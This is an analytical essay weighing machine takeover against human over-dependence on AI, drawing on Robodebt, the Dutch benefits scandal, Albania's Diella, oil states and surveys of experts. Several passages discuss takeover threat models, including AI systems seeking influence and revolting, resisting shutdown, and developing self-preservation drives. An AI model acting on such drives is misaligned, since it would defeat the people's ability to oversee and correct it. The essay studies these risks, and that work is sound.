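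Some industries already prepare for losing systems they depend on. Netflix built a program that randomly shuts down its own servers during working hours to make sure that others take over. Power companies keep some stations that can start without electricity from the grid, and these helped engineers in Spain and Portugal restore power by the morning after the blackout of April 2025. Since January 2025, European law has also required banks to write and test plans for leaving their most important technology suppliers. But Netflix's program tests only whether other machines can take over, and a bank can satisfy the law by moving to another supplier of the same kind of system. A drill for over-dependence has to include a period without any such system.

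Drills in which doctors work without AI can harm patients. Judging by the Swedish breast-screening trial, a clinic that screened 1,000 women this way might miss one or two cancers that it would have found with AI. It could avoid most of that harm by running the AI on the same scans the next day, which would also show what the doctors had missed.

Understanding should be tested separately. Bun's team could plant a fault in the new code, switch off every AI assistant and time how long programmers, including some who joined after the rewrite, took to find it. If the newcomers needed two days and the veterans one, ordinary training would probably close the gap. If only the veterans found it, the team would know that its ability to repair Bun without AI depended on a few people who might leave.

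A failed drill would not prove that the dependence was permanent. To test that, the organisation would need a year and a reasonable budget to retrain staff, restore equipment or build a simpler substitute, and would then have to repeat the drill. If the benefits office could handle its urgent claims by hand again, its dependence was reversible. If it failed again because nobody was left who could teach the work, and no other office or supplier could take it over, that would be the first well-documented case of the lock-in that people fear.

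## Whether governments and voters would give up control

Even if a benefits office can still work by hand, somebody has to be willing to order the software switched off. Ministers, judges and voters can give such orders, and both takeover and over-dependence become more likely if they stop giving them. In the Netherlands and Australia, governments let fairly simple software pick out benefit claimants for years after people began to complain.

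### Dutch parents accused of fraud

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a self-learning program to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud, and staff examined the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that foreign nationality could raise a score. The program didn't show staff why an application had scored high, so they couldn't tell whether the reason was something suspicious in the claim or only the applicant's nationality.

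A family that was selected could be ruined because of how the tax office interpreted the law. A parent who had received €15,000 but couldn't prove one payment of €500 might have to return the full €15,000. Officials also classed many parents as deliberate offenders and refused to let them repay in instalments. The government first estimated that there were about 26,000 victims among parents, and has since recognised more than 40,000.

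The pressure to correct this came mostly from outside the tax office. In 2017 the national ombudsman called for compensation for more than 200 families. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept bringing cases, the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published their findings. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary committee condemned the affair in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

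The software caused only part of the harm. Officials opened some of the harshest investigations without using a risk score, because they suspected particular childminding agencies, and people alone created the repayment rule. But the scores made it easy for officials to treat thousands of families as suspects without having to say why.

### Robodebt

From July 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a government computer, without AI, to compare what benefit recipients had reported with their tax records and send out demands for repayment. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. Spread over 26 fortnights, her wages came out as A$1,000 a fortnight, as if she had hidden a job while on benefits. A clerk with her payslips would have seen the mistake at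 once, but under the scheme she had to disprove the debt herself.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reports. Other counts exceed 500,000 victims. An official inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

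*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, recounts that the government kept the scheme until November 2019, although critics had attacked it heavily by the end of 2016. Recipients forced the change by going to court. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million with A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. Evidence from the inquiry then led to a second settlement, which a judge approved in June 2026, almost 11 years after the scheme began. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that it provides A$475 million for about 125,000 people.

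Robodebt was only partly a case of officials trusting a computer too much. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, found "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the scheme's lack of legal basis from coming to light. Many officials had heard the warnings and carried on because ministers wanted savings. The computer let them run the scheme on a scale that would otherwise have required thousands of clerks, some of whom would probably have objected. Holmes was also dismayed that the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

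Neither government was over-dependent in the full sense. Both could have gone back to older methods within weeks, but they lacked the will to stop, and the people harmed had little influence over them. If a system really were hard to replace, officials would have another reason to wait. But courts, journalists and members of parliament eventually won in both countries while the governments were still defending their decisions.

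The inquiry also counts against Weizenbaum's fear that responsibility disappears when a program decides. Holmes traced decisions to particular people and recommended criminal and civil investigations. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the chapter containing those recommendations stayed secret for nearly two and a half years, and all the investigations have since finished. But establishing who was responsible took a change of government and an inquiry lasting almost a year.

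To prevent a repeat, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a clear way for people to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a body with the power to audit them. Publication would probably have ended Robodebt in its first month, because anyone who had worked for only part of a year could have spotted the false assumption. It would help much less with a large AI model, which contains no such rule to read, so the right to appeal to a person who can overturn the decision matters more there.

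### Albania's AI minister

Albania seems at first to have gone much further. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI avatar, as the world's first AI government minister and promised that it would rid public contracts of corruption. Diella's speech to parliament described its role as "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Some accounts took the appointment at face value, including Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026), which lists choosing the winners of public tenders among Diella's duties.

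There is no good evidence that Diella, Albania's AI minister, has ever decided a public contract. In August 2026 the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Its real work is answering questions on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, where it started as a chatbot in January 2025. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* quotes a later video message in which the avatar reports more than 3 million interactions and help with issuing over 160,000 documents. The newest version finds the right service for a citizen who describes a problem in ordinary language, and prepares the document. The message presents public procurement as a task Diella has been given, but mentions no contract it has decided.

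Albania's Constitutional Court has since left Diella's title of minister with almost no legal meaning. In October 2026 it rejected a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament to the decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister. *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) sets out the court's reasons: Diella is a software platform with no legal personality, the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet, and using a tool cannot create, extend or transfer a public power. Two judges dissented and wanted a full hearing, because they held that a minister has to be a person who can bear political and legal responsibility. They did not accept that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image.

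The ruling also requires human oversight, and officials must be able to suspend a system if somebody may have tampered with it, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The official who holds the legal power always remains responsible. These rules are sensible but can't stop an official from signing whatever the software recommends. The Dutch tax office also had a person look at each file its program selected.

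For now, Diella raises more concern about the people behind it than about the machine. Verfassungsblog notes that it answers to the prime minister's office and government agencies, and that no parliamentary committee oversees it. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built it of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. Diella's own development was not among those tenders, and the investigation is continuing. But if Diella does begin to rank bids, whoever can change its instructions could concentrate power by steering contracts to friends and blaming the software.

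### Do states neglect people they don't need?

These cases show how officials behave while a state still needs its citizens' taxes and work. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that no longer needs them, and compare it with states that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists have argued for decades about how oil affects democracy.

Michael Ross, of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the best-known statistical case in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), which covers 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income, religion and earlier forms of government. The difference was about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale for a country as dependent as Nigeria or Kuwait. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax little and spend generously, so people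 demand less of a say. They can also pay for more soldiers and police. And oil makes a country rich without moving many people into the education and skilled jobs that help them organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011) that comparing countries with one another can mislead. Suppose, with invented scores, that an oil state scores 2 out of 10 for democracy and a country without oil scores 8. Oil may not explain the 6-point gap if the oil state already scored 2 before anybody drilled there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and also checked whether oil states fell behind neighbours with little oil. They found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship, and in some tests oil was associated with more democracy.

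Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in "The Big Oil Change" (2014). Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. Andersen and Ross looked separately at the years since about 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil was associated with less progress towards democracy. This seems the most convincing reading of the dispute, partly because it explains why the longer record shows so little. But it is mainly evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships survive. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

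The evidence from oil applies to AI only in part. If the effect depends on who gets the money, AI should weaken democracy most where the state collects the profits. A country whose citizens pay a foreign company for AI would get no such income, and its government would instead lose taxes on wages with nothing to replace them. The record also gives more reason to worry about China than about the United States, because China's ruling party already governs without competitive elections and would need its people even less. But oil revenue can only pay soldiers, whereas AI might replace them, so the oil record may understate what AI could do.

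Oil-rich states provide much better evidence that people lose their political voice than that the state neglects them. In 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years, yet Kuwaiti citizens still have free health care and well-paid public jobs. Foreigners make up most of Kuwait's workforce but have far fewer rights. If being needed for work protected people, the foreigners should be better off than the citizens. Citizenship, family ties and the ruler's wish for a quiet country seem to count for more. That protection is clearly unreliable, however, since in Equatorial Guinea the ruling family has kept much of the oil money while most people have stayed poor.

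A ruler also has reason to pay for public contentment only when unrest would be dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that generous benefits cost a government 10 billion a year and it expects an uprising to cost 50 billion. The benefits are worth paying for if they cut the yearly chance of an uprising by more than 20 percentage points. If automated policing reduced the cost of an uprising to 5 billion, a ruler who cared only about these costs would not pay for the benefits even if they were certain to prevent one. Real rulers have other motives, but the example shows why the comfort of Kuwaiti citizens is only limited reassurance about how a state with automated police would treat its people.

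### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit's other comparison is with the British monarchy, which still has its titles but has lost nearly all its power. A commenter objected that the loss began with one king's execution and another's overthrow. That is true, but the later losses were peaceful. Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a bill, in 1708. In 1760 George III handed the income from the crown's lands to Parliament in return for a fixed yearly sum. William IV dismissed his government in 1834 and had to take it back five months later, because the prime minister he preferred couldn't win a majority.

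William gave up power without being threatened with execution because he couldn't govern without taxes, and only Parliament could vote them. But Parliament had secured its hold on taxation through a civil war and a revolution, so his weakness still rested on earlier violence. The British case therefore suggests that a ruler can lose control peacefully once someone else holds something the ruler can't do without, but it doesn't show that the other side can acquire it peacefully.

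The Frankish kings of the seventh and eighth centuries may be a closer match. They left their households to a chief steward, the mayor of the palace, who gradually took over royal estates, appointments and the army. Einhard wrote in his ninth-century *Life of Charlemagne* that the last of these kings had little beyond his title, his long hair and his beard, and gave ambassadors answers that others had taught him. In 751 the mayor, Pippin, took the crown with the pope's approval and sent the king to a monastery. The mayors had gained power mostly without attacking the king, although rivals fought wars over the post.

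Einhard served the family that replaced the old kings, so he had reason to make those kings look feeble. Even so, the case supports the third view, that dependence comes first and seizure is the last and easiest step. It gives less support to the idea that people could lose power to AI that does only what they want, because Pippin wanted the crown. The Frankish record has no example of what an AI without aims of its own would resemble, a mayor of the palace who ran everything for a century and never wanted anything for himself.

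### Freeways and ballot papers

Governments and voters also refuse to give up control to machines. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Fortune reported that month that several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide, but its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

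This restrains what an AI system may do, and it worked because California could easily manage without the system. People still own cars and know how to drive them. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that figure holds on freeways, a regulator who stops the cars to keep control may have to accept more injuries. With a few thousand cars, the increase would be small. If driverless cars carried half of California's commuters, many of whom had never learned to drive, the same order would be much harder to give.

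Voters had their own chance to refuse a week earlier. On 3 November, by CNBC's count, 41 local measures in 10 states asked them about restricting data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers" reports that opponents were worried about electricity bills and water and air pollution. Few of the measures concerned whether AI should make decisions for people. A company that loses a vote in one town can also build in another, and the AI it trains there will still reach the first town.

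These votes still matter. Jedlička faulted the gradual accounts for leaving out organised resistance, and nearly 40 towns showed such resistance on one day through ordinary elections. If enough places refuse, computing power will grow more slowly and become more expensive, so the votes would restrain AI even if the voters only meant to protect their water supply. But a company could remove the objection by paying for its own power station and recycling its water, and it would then face no resistance on the question of control.

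On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact doesn't exist yet, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee asked for one in September, as Business Quarter reported in December.

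The measures with legal force in November dealt mostly with traffic, bills and water, and the one aimed at human control is not yet binding. Of the three, California's order is the best evidence that a government can take a decision back from a machine. Burnham's proposal could matter more in the long run, depending on what "human oversight" comes to mean. If a signature at the end of an automated process is enough, the Dutch tax office would have met the requirement. A stricter standard would require the person signing to have access to the reasons, time to disagree and the power to have the work done another way.

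### Signs of control lost or kept

It is fairly easy to measure how long a government takes to suspend a harmful system after the first credible warnings. Suspending Robodebt took about three years from the end of 2016. If governments suspend later and more powerful systems within weeks, they are still in control. The reasons they give for refusing are just as informative. A government that keeps a harmful system because it saves money has a bad reason, but an election can change that. If the government says nothing else can do the work, that is a sign of lock-in, and it would be more worrying still if a court ordered the system off and the government had to ask for years of extra time to comply.

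Approval rates alone are weak evidence of whether officials are still making decisions. If Albanian officials one day accept 99 per cent of Diella's rankings of bids, the rankings may be excellent or nobody may be reading them. Auditors could find out by secretly inserting 100 rankings with obvious mistakes. If officials reject 80 of these, they are still deciding, but if they reject only two, they have handed the decision to Diella, whatever the Constitutional Court says about who is responsible.

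At the national level, the main things to watch are where a government gets its money and who carries out its orders. A government that drew most of its revenue from a handful of AI companies and used machines for most police and military work would have lost two of its main practical reasons to listen to citizens. It might still listen out of habit or principle, but postponed elections, ignored court rulings or new limits on appeals against automated decisions would suggest that it had stopped. If it kept obeying courts even when their rulings cost it a lot of money, that would be strong evidence that it was still listening.

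A government would show its control most convincingly by giving up something it valued to keep that control. California could stop Waymo's freeway trips without giving up much. A defence ministry would provide much stronger evidence if it kept human approval for important decisions while a rival dropped it, as would a treasury that paid every year for staff who could run the tax system by hand.

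## What researchers, forecasters and the public think more likely

The voters who rejected data centres in November were voting on buildings, so their votes don't show whether they fear takeover or over-dependence more. Several surveys are more relevant, but none had the same people rate how likely each danger is, so comparing them means relying on questions about worries, catastrophes and accidents.

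### What worries AI researchers most

A team at University College London asked AI researchers around the world, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the 3,718 answers that the researchers surveyed wrote in their own words in June and July 2024. The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, seven of which are relevant to comparing machine takeover with human over-dependence.

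| Worry | Closer to | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | Takeover | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Takeover | 3.4% |
| Overuse | Over-dependence | 3.3% |
| Uncritical use | Over-dependence | 3.0% |
| Deskilling | Over-dependence | 2.3% |
| Lack of human oversight | Over-dependence | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment | Over-dependence | 1.0% |

Over-dependence was probably the more common worry, though not by much. The over-dependence worries add up to 11.5 per cent and the takeover worries to 7.4 per cent. But the team could put one answer into as many as three categories, so a researcher who wrote that blind trust in AI was eroding people's skills may be counted twice. With the greatest possible overlap, only about 3.8 per cent of the answers would concern over-dependence and 4.0 per cent takeover. The real overlap was probably much smaller, because the shares of all the categories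 add up to about 137 per cent, which means the average answer fell into roughly 1.4 of them.

Which danger ranks higher also depends on how one classifies the borderline answers. Another 3.8 per cent worried that AI is a "black box", and counting them would raise the over-dependence total. The sample answer for "alignment and control" describes making important decisions with AI without knowing whether it is aligned, which is partly a worry about reliance. Both groups are small compared with the 10.6 per cent who named malicious use by people.

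In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the result a corrective to media hype about extinction. The result is good evidence against the idea that most AI researchers think mainly about extinction. It is much weaker evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because nobody asked them.

Researchers' answers in the same survey depended heavily on how the question was asked. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77 per cent chose misinformation when they ticked harms on a list. Only 8.8 per cent named it when they were asked to write down one worry. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since the team invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and got usable responses from 4,260, about 4 per cent.

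### How likely researchers think the worst is

In 2023 a different team, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities, and published the full results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control at 10 per cent or more, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Of the 68 per cent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or more.

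These figures are consistent with the London survey. If a hundred researchers all thought there was a 60 per cent chance of serious harm from over-dependence and a 10 per cent chance of takeover, all hundred might name over-dependence when asked for a single worry. A newspaper could then truthfully report that none of them was most worried about takeover, even though they all gave it a 10 per cent chance.

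The 2023 survey also doesn't show which danger respondents think is more likely. One of its questions was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which covers both a sudden machine takeover and humans gradually becoming irrelevant.

Critics also doubt the sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objects that the organisers left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation and suspects that those who reply are more junior or keener to be heard. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk and framed its questions accordingly. But their own survey had an even lower response rate, so neither sample reliably represents the whole field.

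### Which route people expect

In 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked specialists in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. Of the 135 people they contacted, 75 divided 100 per cent of the probability among five named scenarios and "other". The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each named scenario and 20 per cent for "other".

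On average, respondents gave 18 per cent to the scenario closest to dependence, Christiano's slow decline, in which people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets. They gave 16 per cent to his sudden breakdown, in which AI systems that seek influence revolt, and 16 per cent to a single superintelligence taking control, so the two forms of machine takeover got 32 per cent in total. War and deliberate misuse together got 26 per cent.

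That ranking applies only to catastrophes that permanently ruin humanity's prospects. If automated hospitals failed for two years and then recovered, that would not count, even if many patients died. The respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They disagreed widely, and every scenario received an estimate of 70 per cent or more from at least one of them.

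Individual estimates vary even more. At the extremes, Yampolskiy's is 99 per cent and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is for extinction within a decade, while Carlsmith's similar figure is for permanent disempowerment by 2070. None of these numbers comes with a matching estimate for over-dependence.

One commenter in an online discussion of gradual disempowerment put the chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or loss of democracy at about 40 per cent, and the chance of a direct takeover at perhaps 10 per cent once precautions were in place. Davidson's rough estimate is that gradual disempowerment by aligned AI is much less likely than the alternatives, but he counts power concentration among those alternatives, while the commenter groups it with gradual disempowerment. The two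 may agree more than they appear to, if both expect most people to lose power to other people.

### What divides the experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, to find the beliefs behind such different estimates. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group expects advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

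People in the first group tended to know less about research on AI safety. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Only 21 per cent of the sample were familiar with instrumental convergence, the central idea in the case for takeover. Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they are unfamiliar with the arguments, rather than because they have rejected them.

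The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so each explains about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and they could account for much of the correlation. People who are already worried about these risks also have more reason to learn such terms.

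Field's own experiment suggests that more reading would not change many minds. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts, including an excerpt from Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved only slightly, and he could not show that any text had an effect. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that stage of the study.

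Across the whole sample, 35 per cent agreed that people can always switch a misbehaving AI off. This belief would be false if AI systems resisted shutdown, or if people could no longer manage without them, as at the water company. Field's two clusters mainly concern resistance to shutdown.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held in May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

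Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. An infrastructure error is closer to over-dependence than to takeover, but it can do harm even when people can manage without the AI. If an AI system shut down a power station, people might die even if the staff restarted it by hand the next day.

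Much larger disasters got much lower figures. The panel also considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Experts' median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The best models already complete a skilled programmer's day of work, so the slow case looks hard to defend for software, though robots are still far from the physical ability described in the rapid case.

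Because the table counts deaths, it leaves out much of what people fear, including a peaceful takeover like the one in Asimov's story and a rich society whose citizens have lost all influence. The panel's question about democracy came closer to political control, though it concerned a loss of power to human rulers rather than to machines. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

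### Worry and severity

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who assessed 24 risks in several rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. They chose the three risks that worried them most and, for the risks they knew professionally, estimated how much harm each would cause between 2025 and 2030.

"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth among the experts' worries but only twentieth in severity. They put the chance of AI that pursues its own goals causing a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17 per cent if nobody takes extra precautions, and 9 per cent with sensible, affordable ones.

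The two rankings differ partly because everyone could name a worry but only specialists judged severity. People also worry about over-reliance because it is familiar and already under way, but few expect it to kill a million people in five years. Slow dangers also rank lower over such a short period. The imaginary water company took fifteen years to become dependent, so its dependence would not show up in a study ending in 2030.

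The category also differs from over-dependence as a danger to society. It covers emotional attachment to chatbots, while systems that nobody can explain and the loss of human agency each have separate headings. An expert who feared what happened to the water company would have had to divide that fear between at least three risks.

The 17 per cent and the 1 per cent or less that the forecasting panel gave for 2030 are estimates of different things. MIT FutureTech defined a harm as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a lasting global collapse of democracy, among other possibilities. For the forecasters, a catastrophe had to kill around 800 million people. The MIT study also reports means, which a few high answers can raise sharply. If nine experts say 1 per cent and a tenth says 91 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is 10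 per cent.

Many experts are more worried about what people will do with AI than about machine takeover or over-dependence. In the MIT study, the most common worry was weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the concentration of power. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts in 2026, their main concerns included lost jobs, democratic decline and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to supervise them.

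### What the public fears

In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University pollsters that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data reported the figure in November in "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI". A person can be somewhat concerned about a threat, such as a house fire, and still think it very unlikely, so the figure does not show how many Americans expect the threat from AI to come true.

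Many people also worry that AI will erode human abilities. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 53 per cent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and only 16 per cent expected it to make them better. Pew asked the 57 per cent who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27 per cent of this group, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships.

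Large shares of both the public and the researchers take the possibility of disaster seriously when a pollster raises it, but both groups more often mention ordinary concerns when they answer in their own words. The two American polls were taken 15 months apart, though, and Coxon's resignation had brought extinction into the news before the later one. The same open question might get different answers now.

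### How far opinion counts as evidence

AI researchers' opinions are most useful on whether training produces systems with hidden aims, because they build and test AI systems. They have no special knowledge of whether hospitals keep their paper procedures or whether ministers would obey a court. Grid operators, hospital managers and civil servants know more about these questions, but the surveys included few of them. The experts surveyed therefore know more about takeover than about over-dependence. Even on takeover, AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

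Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting machine takeovers. The panel's shorter-term forecasts will at least be testable. Multiplying its medians gives roughly a 16 per cent chance of a major AI-driven accident by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035. Whether an accident happens would be only weak evidence of how accurate such a forecast was, but results on dozens of similar questions would show whose longer-term forecasts deserve more trust.

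A better survey would give the same people two questions with the same deadline and a similar scale of harm. The first would be how likely it is that by 2050 AI systems will control the government of a large country against its people's will for at least a month. The second would be how likely it is that by 2050 a country of that size will lose an essential service for at least a month because an AI system has failed and nobody can repair or replace it. A third question, how much more likely the takeover would be if the failure had already happened, would test the view that people would lose control of AI by depending on it.
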